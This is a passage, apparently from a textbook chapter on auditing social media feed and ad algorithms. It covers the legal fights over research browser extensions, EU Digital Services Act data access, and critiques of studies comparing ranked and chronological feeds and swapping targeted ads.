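Participants' consent does not bind the platform. Large platforms' terms of service typically prohibit automated data collection without permission, and everyone with an account has accepted those terms. In November 2024, X added a charge of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who uses automated means to view more than a million posts in a day. An extension that copies only what a participant scrolls past is quite different from ordinary scraping, but one that imitates scrolling to fetch more posts for reranking resembles it more closely.

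The best-known dispute began in 2020, when Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues at New York University released a browser extension called Ad Observer. Volunteers who installed it sent the researchers the political advertisements in their Facebook feeds, along with Facebook's explanation of why they had been shown each one. The team published the results through its Ad Observatory. Facebook's existing public library of political advertisements did not contain this targeting information. In October 2020, weeks before the presidential election, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop, and they refused. On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its advertising library data and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking popular posts.

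Facebook argued that the extension scraped data in breach of its terms and had been built to avoid detection. It also objected that the extension collected usernames, advertisements and profile links from people who had never installed it or agreed to the collection. The Cambridge Analytica scandal had also involved data on people who had not consented. About 270,000 people had agreed to use a quiz app that harvested data on up to 87 million, most of them friends of those who installed it. Facebook's resulting settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required it to run a stricter privacy programme, and Facebook cited this settlement to justify its action. It also offered researchers its own data set on the targeting of political advertisements before the 2020 election.

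The researchers answered that the people in question were advertisers, who had paid to show their messages to the public. They said the extension did not collect the posts or personal details of volunteers' friends. Mozilla reviewed the code and came to the same conclusion. The researchers also found Facebook's data set inadequate because it left out advertisements shown fewer than 100 times. Edelson pointed out that the suspension came hours after the team had told Facebook that it was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol.

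Two days after the suspension, an FTC official wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook then conceded that the order, its strongest legal justification, had not directly required the suspensions. Its concern about bystanders would have been more persuasive against an extension that copied whole feeds, as reranking extensions do.

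No court ruled on the dispute. Ad Observer could keep working because it ran in the volunteers' browsers and did not need the researchers' accounts. But the team lost data it had been using for other projects. Auditors who depend on a platform's cooperation for other work risk similar retaliation.

### What US courts have decided

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. For years, researchers feared that breaking a website's terms might be a crime under the Act. Christian Sandvig, lead author of the audit designs described earlier, and several colleagues challenged the law because they wanted to use fake accounts to test job websites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington found that breaking the websites' terms in this way would not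 violate the Act. The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for money. It held that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not when they misuse information they are entitled to see.

Participants are entitled to see their own feeds, so copying them through an extension should be fairly safe under *Van Buren*, but an earlier ruling, made in 2016 by the federal appeals court for the western states, leaves some doubt. Power Ventures, a company that collected people's Facebook data with their permission, had continued after Facebook formally demanded that it stop and blocked its internet addresses. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough after the demand. Power Ventures connected to Facebook from its own computers,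 whereas an extension works inside a browser where the participant is already logged in. It is uncertain how much this difference would matter in court.

Platforms can also sue for breach of contract. In 2022, the same appeals court found that hiQ, a data company, had probably not broken the hacking law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. But later that year a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had gathered posts from X for critical reports. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X mainly wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

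These cases all concern data collection. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to settle the legal position of extensions that alter a feed. He planned an extension that would let Facebook users unfollow everyone at once, and a study of how an empty feed affected them. In 2024, with the help of the Knight First Amendment Institute, he asked a court to declare that a federal law protecting tools for filtering content covered his extension. The judge dismissed the case that November because Zuckerman had not yet built the extension. The ruling did not decide whether a platform could stop extensions like those used in reranking experiments.

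### Data access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has gone further than the United States by giving researchers a legal right to some platform data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. Facebook and X have been on the list of these services since 2023. The European Commission added Reddit in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so the list now includes all three platforms from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

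Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Under paragraph 12, researchers at universities and non-profit organizations can apply directly to a platform for data that is publicly accessible on its site. Under paragraph 4, researchers apply to a national regulator for data that the public cannot see. According to European Commission guidance (2025), these "vetted researchers" must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. The risks include harm to elections, fundamental rights and mental health.

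A delegated act, a set of detailed rules the Commission adopts under a law, opened the second route in October 2025. Most of the platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so most decisions fall to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The regulator awards vetted status and then sends the platform a reasoned request for the data on the researcher's behalf, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Under the DSA, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

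The second route could fill gaps in the data that an extension collects. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a keynote in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS suggested that platforms might hold user profiles, records of interactions and labels for problematic content, among other data. Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own A/B tests. With such data, an auditor might learn which posts X considered for Nora and rejected. Researchers need not be based in the EU, but they must apply separately for each platform, and those who study only American feeds would struggle to show that their work concerns risks in Europe.

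Neither route gives anyone the right to change a feed. Article 40 covers access to data, so reranking experiments in Europe still depend on participants' consent and could still breach the platforms' terms. Another provision requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling, which helps a little. An auditor can ask participants to switch to that feed and measure the effect without altering any pages.

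The DSA also requires these platforms to undergo a different kind of independent audit every year, carried out by professional firms that the platforms hire. *Beyond the Checkbox* found that in the first reports, from late 2024, these firms used standards inherited from financial auditing. They inspected documents, interviewed managers and checked that controls existed. Such methods can miss false explanations. In one earlier study, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for showing 34% of the videos seen by accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have accepted this, while one using a sock puppet or an extension could discover that it was false.

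### Enforcement in late 2026

The route to non-public data has so far produced very little. The European Commission counted 49 applications by May 19, 2026. According to Bruns's account of Weller's keynote, regulators had approved none of them by mid-September. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application nearly four months later on five of seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not proved its vetted status or shown in enough detail that it was independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot on this procedure, so inexperience does little to explain the rejection.

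Researchers' access to public data depends heavily on the platform. Bruns reports elsewhere that X rejected about three quarters of researchers' applications and TikTok approved about the same share. Platforms also disagree about which data counts as public. This disagreement matters for feed audits because Nora's feed is mostly public posts, but nobody else can see which posts she is shown or in what order.

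Under the DSA, the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access to public data too difficult. In December 2025, it issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission objected that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting such data independently, including by scraping. That objection gives European auditors a good argument against terms that prohibit all collection, at least for public posts.

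X has since proposed remedies for infringements behind the fine, and the Commission accepted them in July 2026 (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision that imposed the fine. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case, and that the Commission says it is ready to defend the fine in court. Peers notes that the case law has not settled whether private parties can sue a platform for breaching the DSA, so a research team that X turns away may have to wait for a regulator to act.

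## Measuring what people are shown and separating the algorithm's part from the user's

An auditor uses the records from the observational phase to describe what the platform showed people, then tries to determine how much of it was due to the algorithm. Both steps depend on which items the auditor counts.

### Loaded, visible, clicked and sought out

A platform often sends the browser more posts than the user scrolls to. An auditor therefore has to distinguish loaded items from visible ones, which enter the browser window, and count only the visible ones as exposure. Users click on a few of these, and they also seek items out by searching, typing an address or opening someone's profile.

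Suppose X sends Nora 70 posts one evening, 14 of them angry. She scrolls past the first 40, which include 12 of the angry ones, and clicks on five posts, three of them angry. Then she opens the profile of a politician she can't stand and reads ten posts there, nine of them angry.

| What the auditor counts | Angry posts | All posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded in the feed | 14 | 70 | 20% |
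| Visible in the feed | 12 | 40 | 30% |
| Clicked in the feed | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Sought out on the profile | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Visible anywhere on X | 21 | 50 | 42% |

Every figure is correct, but only the second measures what the feed showed Nora. The 60% depends heavily on her own taste, and an auditor who reported it as the share of anger in her feed would be giving twice the true share. The 42% covers her whole evening on X, including the posts she went looking for.

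In the observation week of Wang and colleagues' audit of X in late 2023, the average participant saw 1,306 tweets. Of these, 24.0% were in the algorithmic For You timeline, 9.4% in the chronological Following timeline and 66.6% elsewhere on the site, for example on profiles. Links to news appeared in 1.6% of For You tweets, 7.5% of Following tweets and 1.0% of the rest. Multiplying these averages gives roughly five, nine and nine tweets with news links per person. The Following timeline supplied less than a tenth of the tweets but about two fifths of those with news links. An auditor who recorded only the For You timeline would have missed most of the tweets and most of the news links.

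Few studies measure exposure as closely as Wang and colleagues did. Many extensions save a copy of the whole page, including items further down than the participant scrolled, and participants may not read even the posts that were visible. Clicks and visits are also harder to track than they seem, because a browser's built-in history records when a page first loads but not when the user returns to it in an open tab.

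### Why a skewed feed does not prove a skewed algorithm

If 30% of the posts in Nora's feed are angry, the cause could be X, Nora or both. She chose which accounts to follow, and some of them may write almost only angry posts. She also replied to angry posts all autumn, so the algorithm predicts that she will reply to more of them. X decided how much a predicted reply should count in the ranking. Her feed reflects all of these factors, and a record of it isn't enough to work out how much each contributed. Comparing her feed with her calmer brother's wouldn't help, since they differ in too many other ways.

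Counting clicks on recommendations can also mislead. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves, notices a recommended winter hat and clicks on it. That click counts toward the recommender's traffic, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Estimates based on such counts attributed roughly 10–30% of site activity and revenue to recommenders, which probably overstates the recommenders' effect. To measure that effect, researchers need to estimate what the same person would have seen or done without the algorithm.

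### Comparing what Google showed with what people chose

One approach is to record separately what people are shown and what they choose, then see which is more partisan. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, did this with the same participants around the US elections of 2018 and 2020. Their extension saved the first page of results from each Google search. They also recorded follows (visits to a result straight after the search) and overall engagement (all the web addresses participants visited). They collected about 333,000 result pages from 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020.

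The researchers scored each news site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by registered Democrats) to 1 (shared only by registered Republicans). They gave higher-ranked results more weight because people pay more attention to the top of a page. To do this, they averaged the scores from the top of the page down to each rank, then averaged those averages. If a page's three news links score 0.6, 0 and 0, in that order, the running averages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, so the page scores 0.37, compared with 0.2 for a plain average.

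They then subtracted the average score of strong Democrats from that of strong Republicans:

| Partisan gap in news | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited anywhere on the web | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap in what Google showed people in 2020 was slightly larger than the difference between the scores of *The Washington Post* (−0.234) and *The New York Times* (−0.260). Participants' choices differed much more than their search results did. The small differences in exposure became inconsistent once the researchers accounted for demographics and search queries. Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' choices, not Google's algorithm, mainly drove their engagement with partisan news.

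Their figures for unreliable news are harder to interpret because the denominators differ. In 2018, 2.05% of the average participant's result pages contained at least one unreliable news site, compared with 2.36% for follows and 3.03% for overall engagement. Because a single unreliable link is enough to count a page, exposure would have been lower as a share of all links shown.

This design is good at detecting whether Google personalized its results by party. It can't detect a slant that Google applied to everyone, because the gap would be zero if strong Democrats and strong Republicans received the same slanted page. The widest gap reflects more than users' choices, because people reach many news sites through Facebook or other platforms, whose algorithms influence what they visit.

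### Checking who had already subscribed

YouTube can recommend videos without a search query, so Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, linked each recommendation to the viewer's subscriptions and earlier attitudes. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them. It also saved the subscribe button, which shows whether the viewer already subscribed to the channel.

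The researchers used experts' lists to identify 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized, and 290 extremist ones, such as those of white supremacists. Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and only 6% watched any from an extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 92.9% of views of alternative channels and 84.7% of views of extremist ones.

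Attitudes measured before the study also predicted viewing. Many participants had answered questions about sexism and racial resentment in a 2018 survey. Chen and colleagues' model predicted that an otherwise typical person would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week if they had the lowest hostile sexism score and 383 minutes if they had the highest.

They then counted how often viewers fell into a "rabbit hole", adding one condition at a time:

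| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Also moved to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Also did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Also did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The choice of denominator also matters here. Three percent of American adults would be several million people in less than half a year, even though one visit in 10,000 sounds negligible.

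Subscriptions are also an imperfect sign of independent choice. The last two conditions would exclude someone who subscribed to an extremist channel in 2018 because YouTube kept recommending it. The 2018 survey does not resolve this problem, because recommendations could have influenced people's attitudes before they answered it. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, so the people most open to such videos may have found them before then. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound for 2020 and make no claim about earlier years.

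### Two feeds from one person at the same moment

A more direct method is to compare two feeds for the same person, one ranked by the algorithm and one showing the newest posts from accounts they follow. The person's age, politics and friends are the same for both, so they cannot explain a difference between the feeds.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) made this kind of comparison and found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic tweets. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) added the users' own judgments. In February 2023, the researchers' browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for each participant, covering the screen so that the participant could not read them yet. At the same time, the researchers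 fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed. On average, 2.35 tweets appeared in both sets. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order without being told which feed each came from. The final data covered 806 people, some of whom took part up to four times.

The difference between the feeds can be written as a formula. For each user, let r be the share of some type of content in the ranked feed and b its share in the baseline feed. With n users, the average difference is:

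D = [(r₁ − b₁) + (r₂ − b₂) + … + (rₙ − bₙ)] / n

Suppose an auditor counts angry posts in ten-post feeds from Nora, her brother and a friend:

| User | Ranked feed (r) | Baseline feed (b) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| Her brother | 0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Their friend | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

D is 0.2 divided by 3, or about 0.067, so the ranked feeds contain about 6.7 percentage points more anger on average. The algorithm added twice as much anger to Nora's brother's feed as to hers, and most of the anger in hers came from accounts she follows. Someone who saw only the ranked feeds would wrongly conclude that the algorithm added the most anger to Nora's feed.

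Milli and colleagues use the same calculation, but first average each user's results across rounds so that people who took part four times don't count more. Tweets expressing hostility towards the opposing political side made up 8.5% of the chronological feeds and 11.6% of the ranked ones, so D was 3.1 percentage points, or 0.24 standard deviations. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17 standard deviations).

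The researchers used a paired permutation test to check whether chance could explain such differences. The test randomly swaps the labels "ranked" and "chronological" within some users' pairs, recalculates D and repeats this many times. If the shuffled data rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. For hostility, the probability of shuffling producing such a large difference was 0.0002.

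Such a difference could still reflect what users want. Perhaps Nora likes angry posts and the algorithm finds them for her. Milli and colleagues therefore asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Participants rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated political tweets in the ranked feed lower than political tweets in the chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations). At least for politics, the algorithm was not just showing people what they said they wanted.

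The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person valued most. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed, mainly because it included fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. A feed based on stated preferences might be calmer but more one-sided, although the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

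### What the chronological baseline leaves out

A chronological feed is a convenient baseline, but it may differ from what people would see if the algorithm had never existed. Nora may have found some of the accounts she follows through the For You feed, and the people who run those accounts may have learned that angry posts get replies. If so, the algorithm has already made the baseline angrier, and subtracting that baseline hides part of the algorithm's influence. Milli and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

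Chronological order is also biased towards accounts that post often. If a newspaper posts 60 times a day and Nora's friends each post once, the newspaper will dominate her Following feed. The auditor may then find that the algorithm suppresses news, but could just as well conclude that chronological order inflates it. Experiments that switch people to a chronological feed have the same ambiguity.

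Only the For You feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so D combines the effect of adding those posts with the effect of ranking. An auditor can report that posts in the For You feed are angrier than those in the Following feed, but can't tell from D whether the ranking formula is responsible.

The comparison also covers only the top of the feed at one moment. Milli and colleagues found similar results with the first five tweets instead of the first ten, but their data can't show how the difference develops over months of use.

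### Later comparisons on X

The findings of Milli and colleagues describe Twitter in early 2023. Two later studies compared the feeds on X in autumn 2024, and each fixed one of the problems with the baseline.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected both X feeds from 715 American users and analyzed only posts from accounts each person followed. They tested whether the values a post expressed predicted its promotion to the For You feed. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and less likely to promote posts about caring for others.

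The researchers also asked participants about their own values and used a rank correlation to measure alignment. The correlation is 1 if two rankings match perfectly and −1 if one reverses the other. Participants' values had a correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, but −0.150 with the values the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a second study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

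Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause some of this. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to matched less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. If people reply in order to argue, and the algorithm treats a reply as a sign of interest, it will show them more posts they disagree with, which would explain Nora's feed. However, the evidence on individual behaviour comes from only 961 labelled actions by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. The researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test.

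If the explanation is right, it also limits how far anyone can separate the algorithm's part from the user's. Nora would see fewer angry posts if she never replied to them, but her replies would not have this effect if X gave them less weight. Because the two causes multiply each other, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the anger is due to her.

Morosini and colleagues fixed the political views of their AI-run accounts before the accounts saw any posts, so X's past recommendations could not have shaped those views. The For You feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the Following feed. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed right-leaning accounts fewer of them. But the artificial accounts lacked the years of history that real users have.

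Both studies collected their data before X published its rewritten ranking code, so auditors would have to repeat the comparison to know whether the results still hold.

### Replaying real histories through bots

A paired comparison shows what the algorithm offers a user now, but not where it would lead someone who only followed its suggestions. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, studied this with sock puppets that copied real people. These people's viewing histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022.

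For each chosen user, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the same 60 videos as the user, in the same order, so that YouTube had the same viewing history for all four. One bot, the control, then watched the user's next 60 videos. The other three each watched 60 videos chosen by a fixed rule. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

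The researchers scored each video's partisanship and subtracted the average for a rule-following bot from the average for the control bot:

preference = experience − algorithm

If the control's videos average 0.20 on a scale where higher scores are further right, and the sidebar bot's videos average 0.12, the preference is 0.08. A positive result means the real person watched more partisan videos than the algorithm alone would have supplied.

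Hosseinmardi and colleagues chose 125 histories and deliberately included many that were mostly far-right, because these made up only 1.12% of the full sample. They repeated most runs because YouTube's suggestions vary even between identical accounts. For centrist users, the four bots ended up with similar videos. For heavy viewers of far-right channels, the rule-following bots drifted towards the centre while the control did not. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 increased the gap in scores between the control and the rule-following bots by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 more would increase it by about 0.05, compared with a standard deviation of 0.08 in the scores.

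In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still included a few after 90. When bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the homepage took even longer to adjust, but the sidebar did not.

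These results are good evidence that YouTube's suggestions in early 2023 did not, on average, pull viewers towards the far right, but the word "preference" is too strong. Real people saw YouTube's recommendations while watching their 60 videos and probably accepted some of them, yet the subtraction counts those videos as the user's preference. A random pick from the sidebar also differs from a human choice. If 29 of 30 suggestions are moderate and one is extreme, a bot that picks at random will usually click on a moderate one, while a committed partisan may choose the extreme one. The algorithm can therefore regularly help such a person find the next extreme video even if its average suggestion is moderate.

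The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues can't rule out that YouTube responds differently to viewing at a normal pace. Researchers can't use the method to test claims about YouTube before its 2019 changes either, because that version of the algorithm no longer exists.

### Errors in the labels

Each of these comparisons requires labelled content, and few audits can have experts read every post. Robertson and colleagues labelled whole websites, so a false story in *The New York Times* counted as reliable. Their partisanship scores covered only 21.7% of the sites they classed as news. Chen and colleagues labelled whole channels. Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for 21.8% of the time spent on alternative channels, so their results depend noticeably on whether it is included. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had no score for 20% of their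 videos, so they left these out of the main analysis and rechecked the results with estimated scores.

A classifier's errors affect a paired comparison in a predictable way. Suppose it catches a fraction s of the angry posts and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others. If the true share of angry posts is p, the auditor will measure:

measured share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Let s be 0.80 and f be 0.05. If the ranked feed is really 30% angry and the baseline 20%, the auditor will measure 27.5% and 20%. The measured difference is 7.5 percentage points instead of 10, but its direction is correct. Equal error rates in both feeds therefore make the algorithm's effect look smaller than it is.

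Error rates that differ between the feeds are more dangerous because they can create a false effect. Strangers' posts in a For You feed may contain more sarcasm or unfamiliar slang, which the classifier could mistake for anger. If it wrongly flags 10% of the calm posts there but 5% of those in the baseline, two feeds in which 20% of posts are angry will appear to differ by four percentage points.

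When content is rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can produce mostly false positives. If 1% of posts are extremist, and the classifier again flags 80% of extremist posts and 5% of other posts, it will flag 5.75% of all posts. Only about one in seven of those will be extremist.

Milli and colleagues guarded against labelling errors by using two sets of labels. Participants judged the tweets, and the language model GPT-4 answered the same questions about each tweet's content. Participants may misread the feelings of people they disagree with, while GPT-4 received only the text, without any images. Both sets of labels led to broadly the same conclusions, which makes it less likely that either weakness produced the result. An auditor who relies on a single classifier can have people check a random sample from each feed, and should calculate each feed's error rates separately.

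## Swapping content between users: the audit of targeted advertising

Comparing two feeds shows how they differ, but an auditor has to change what people see to learn how much the difference matters to them. Some advertising audits, such as *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), examine the settings a platform offers, in this case Facebook's ad controls. Lam and colleagues instead showed each participant somebody else's ads. They wanted to test the industry's claim that ads work better on the people they are aimed at, because this claim helps justify collecting so much browsing data.

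For one week, the extension recorded the ads that 244 people usually saw. In the second week, it replaced each person's ads with ads it had collected from a partner, whom the researchers had randomly assigned at the start of the study.

### Why the researchers swapped ads

Suppose Nora has been shopping for hiking boots and is paired with a retired man who likes fishing. In the second week, she sees his ads for fishing reels and he sees her ads for boots. The ads appear in the same places on the page as before, and a real advertising system chose each of them for a real person, whereas ads drawn at random might form a mixture that nobody would ever receive. Lam and colleagues call the swap an ablation, a machine learning term for removing one part of a system to learn what it contributes.

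Random pairing also makes some pairs much more alike than others. Two keen hikers of the same age might barely notice the swap, whereas Nora and the fisherman would. An auditor could check whether interest in the ads falls further when partners have less in common. If it does, that would be good evidence that the match between person and ad matters. Lam and colleagues give this variety as a reason for pairing people at random, but they report no such analysis.

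Researchers can also study targeting without altering any pages. Acquisti's *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* describes two online experiments, with 487 and 490 participants, that compare products from people's targeted ads with competing products from a web search and with random products. Researchers can compare prices and sellers this way, but participants judge a list of products instead of coming across ads as they browse.

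A swap removes more than personal targeting, because Lam and colleagues count every ad a person receives as targeted, including ads chosen to suit the page. If Nora searches for a plumber, the swap may replace a useful ad for a plumber with one for fishing reels. Her swap partner's ads may also suit her worse than ads aimed at the general public. The study therefore measures the value of receiving your own ads instead of a stranger's, which is probably greater than the value of targeted ads over untargeted ones.

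### Finding and replacing the ads

The extension found ads with its built-in ad blocker, AdNauseam. It replaced each one with one of the partner's ads, which it requested from the researchers' server. It also recorded whether each ad entered the visible part of the browser window.

To check how well the extension detected ads, the researchers took a random sample of 150 web addresses that participants had visited. One researcher opened each page and counted the ads by hand. The extension had a median coverage of 80% and a miss rate of 15.3%. By the researchers' definitions, these figures should add up to 100%, but the researchers do not explain the discrepancy. A manual count is also an imperfect check, because a page may show a different number of ads on each visit.

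The extension could replace only the ads it detected, so participants probably still saw some of their own ads in the second week. It may not have replaced every ad it detected either, since it recorded 121,489 original ads that week but only 104,669 replacements, or about 86 for every 100 originals.

Over the two weeks, participants viewed about a fifth of the 314,762 ads in the final data and clicked on only 123. With so few clicks, the researchers had to rely mainly on surveys to compare people's responses.

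### How participants rated a stranger's ads

Both surveys began with a collage of up to 40 ads that the participant had seen that week. Participants rated their interest in these ads and how well the ads represented them, on scales from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. They then answered the same questions about up to 24 individual ads, including some they had not seen.

| Average rating | Own ads | Partner's ads |
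|---|---|---|
| Interest (collage) | 3.89 | 2.74 |
| Feeling represented (collage) | 4.10 | 2.77 |
| Interest (individual ads) | 3.72 | 2.93 |
| Feeling represented (individual ads) | 3.90 | 3.14 |

All four differences are statistically significant. People clearly preferred their own ads, although even those left them close to neutral.

The surveys also tested whether participants recognized individual ads. In the first week, they recognized 40.9% of the ads they had seen and wrongly claimed to recognize 20.8% of those they had not. After the swap, these figures rose to 43.0% and 27.4%, but only the rise in false recognition was significant. The gap between correct and false recognition shrank from 20.1 to 15.6 percentage points, so participants had become worse at telling which ads they had seen.

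Lam and colleagues suggest that participants falsely recognized their own ads, which the extension had hidden, because the ads resembled those they usually received. But participants may have seen some of the hidden ads on their phones, where the extension could not record them, so some of this "false" recognition may have been correct.

### Differences by race and gender

Black participants were the most interested in their own ads, with an average rating of 5.00, compared with 3.84 for Asian, 3.75 for Hispanic and 3.70 for white participants. After the swap, interest fell by 1.50 points among Black participants, 1.25 among Hispanic, 1.22 among Asian and 1.06 among white participants. It fell by 1.34 points among women, 1.33 among non-binary people and 0.93 among men.

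Lam and colleagues think personalized content may be more valuable to people outside the social default, and they warn that removing all targeting could harm some groups. The evidence is weak, since the sample included only 30 Black and 13 non-binary participants. The combination of race and gender had a significant effect on how much participants' interest fell, but neither did on its own. Neither race nor gender had a significant effect on how much less represented participants felt.

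Random pairing could also have produced the racial pattern. About 62% of participants were white and 12% were Black, so white participants usually had white partners, while Black participants rarely had Black ones. If ads differ by race, the swap changed Black participants' ads more. Their interest may have fallen further for that reason, even if personalization is no more valuable to them than to anyone else. The researchers could test this by comparing only participants whose partners were of another race.

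### Did people get used to the new ads?

Between the two surveys, over the second week, participants' interest in their partner's ads rose by a surprising 16.9% on average, and their sense of being represented by those ads rose by 17.7%. For their own ads, the changes were −1.6% and +2.0%. Lam and colleagues infer that a substantial part of targeting's success may come from familiarity, meaning that people respond well to their usual ads partly because they keep seeing similar ones. Lam (2023), in *Broadening the Algorithm Auditing Lens to Investigate Targeted Advertising*, goes further, concluding that targeting probably works through repeated exposure "rather than inherent user benefit".

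If this is right, advertisers could get some of the benefits of targeting by repeating ordinary ads, without tracking anyone. But the percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Lam and colleagues write that the increases exceed one point on the seven-point scale. A 17% rise would exceed one point only if the starting rating were above 5.9, and the average for partners' ads was near 3. If 2.93 was the rating before the swap, the rise was 0.50 points. If it was the rating afterwards, which seems more likely, the earlier rating was about 2.51 and the rise was 0.42. In that case, a week of exposure closed roughly a third of the gap between people's ratings of their partner's ads and of their own.

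Even this may be too high. The researchers do not explain how they calculated the percentages, and averaging each person's percentage change would exaggerate the rise. For example, if one participant's rating rises from 2 to 3 (50%) and another's falls from 3 to 2 (33%), their average rating stays the same, but the average of the two percentage changes is about +8%. The researchers seem to have used this method, because they describe ratings of people's own ads as slightly lower in the second week but report a 2.0% rise in feeling represented by those ads.

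Their statistical model doesn't settle the matter either. In simplified form, it is:

rating = a + b × (second week) + c × (own ad) + other factors

Here b is the average change between the surveys for all ads together. It was significant for recognition but not for interest or feeling represented. The reported changes in interest, a rise of 0.50 for partners' ads and a fall of 0.06 for people's own, are too unequal to cancel each other out. They average +0.22, which would probably have been significant in a model with thousands of ratings. The true rise for partners' ads may therefore have been much smaller than half a point.

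To test whether the two kinds of ads changed differently, the model needs another term:

d × (second week) × (own ad)

If people warmed only to their partners' ads, d would be negative. Lam and colleagues report no test of this kind.

### The missing control group

No group kept its own ads throughout, but participants' ratings of their own ads partly substitute for such a control group. If people had been in a better mood for the final survey, those ratings should have risen too, but they hardly changed.

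But the surveys also differed in their mix of ads. Partners' ads made up about a third of the individual ads in the midpoint survey and about two thirds in the final one. An ad for a fishing reel may look less odd among other fishing ads than among ads for boots. Participants could therefore have rated their partners' ads higher in the final survey without having grown to like them.

The two weeks also differed in ad volume and dropout. The software recorded 37% more original ads in the second week than in the first. Dropout rose from 14% during the first week of browsing to 21% during the second. People who disliked the new ads may have been more likely to leave, which would make the remaining participants look more tolerant of them. Without a comparison group whose ads were not swapped, nobody can tell whether the swap caused either change.

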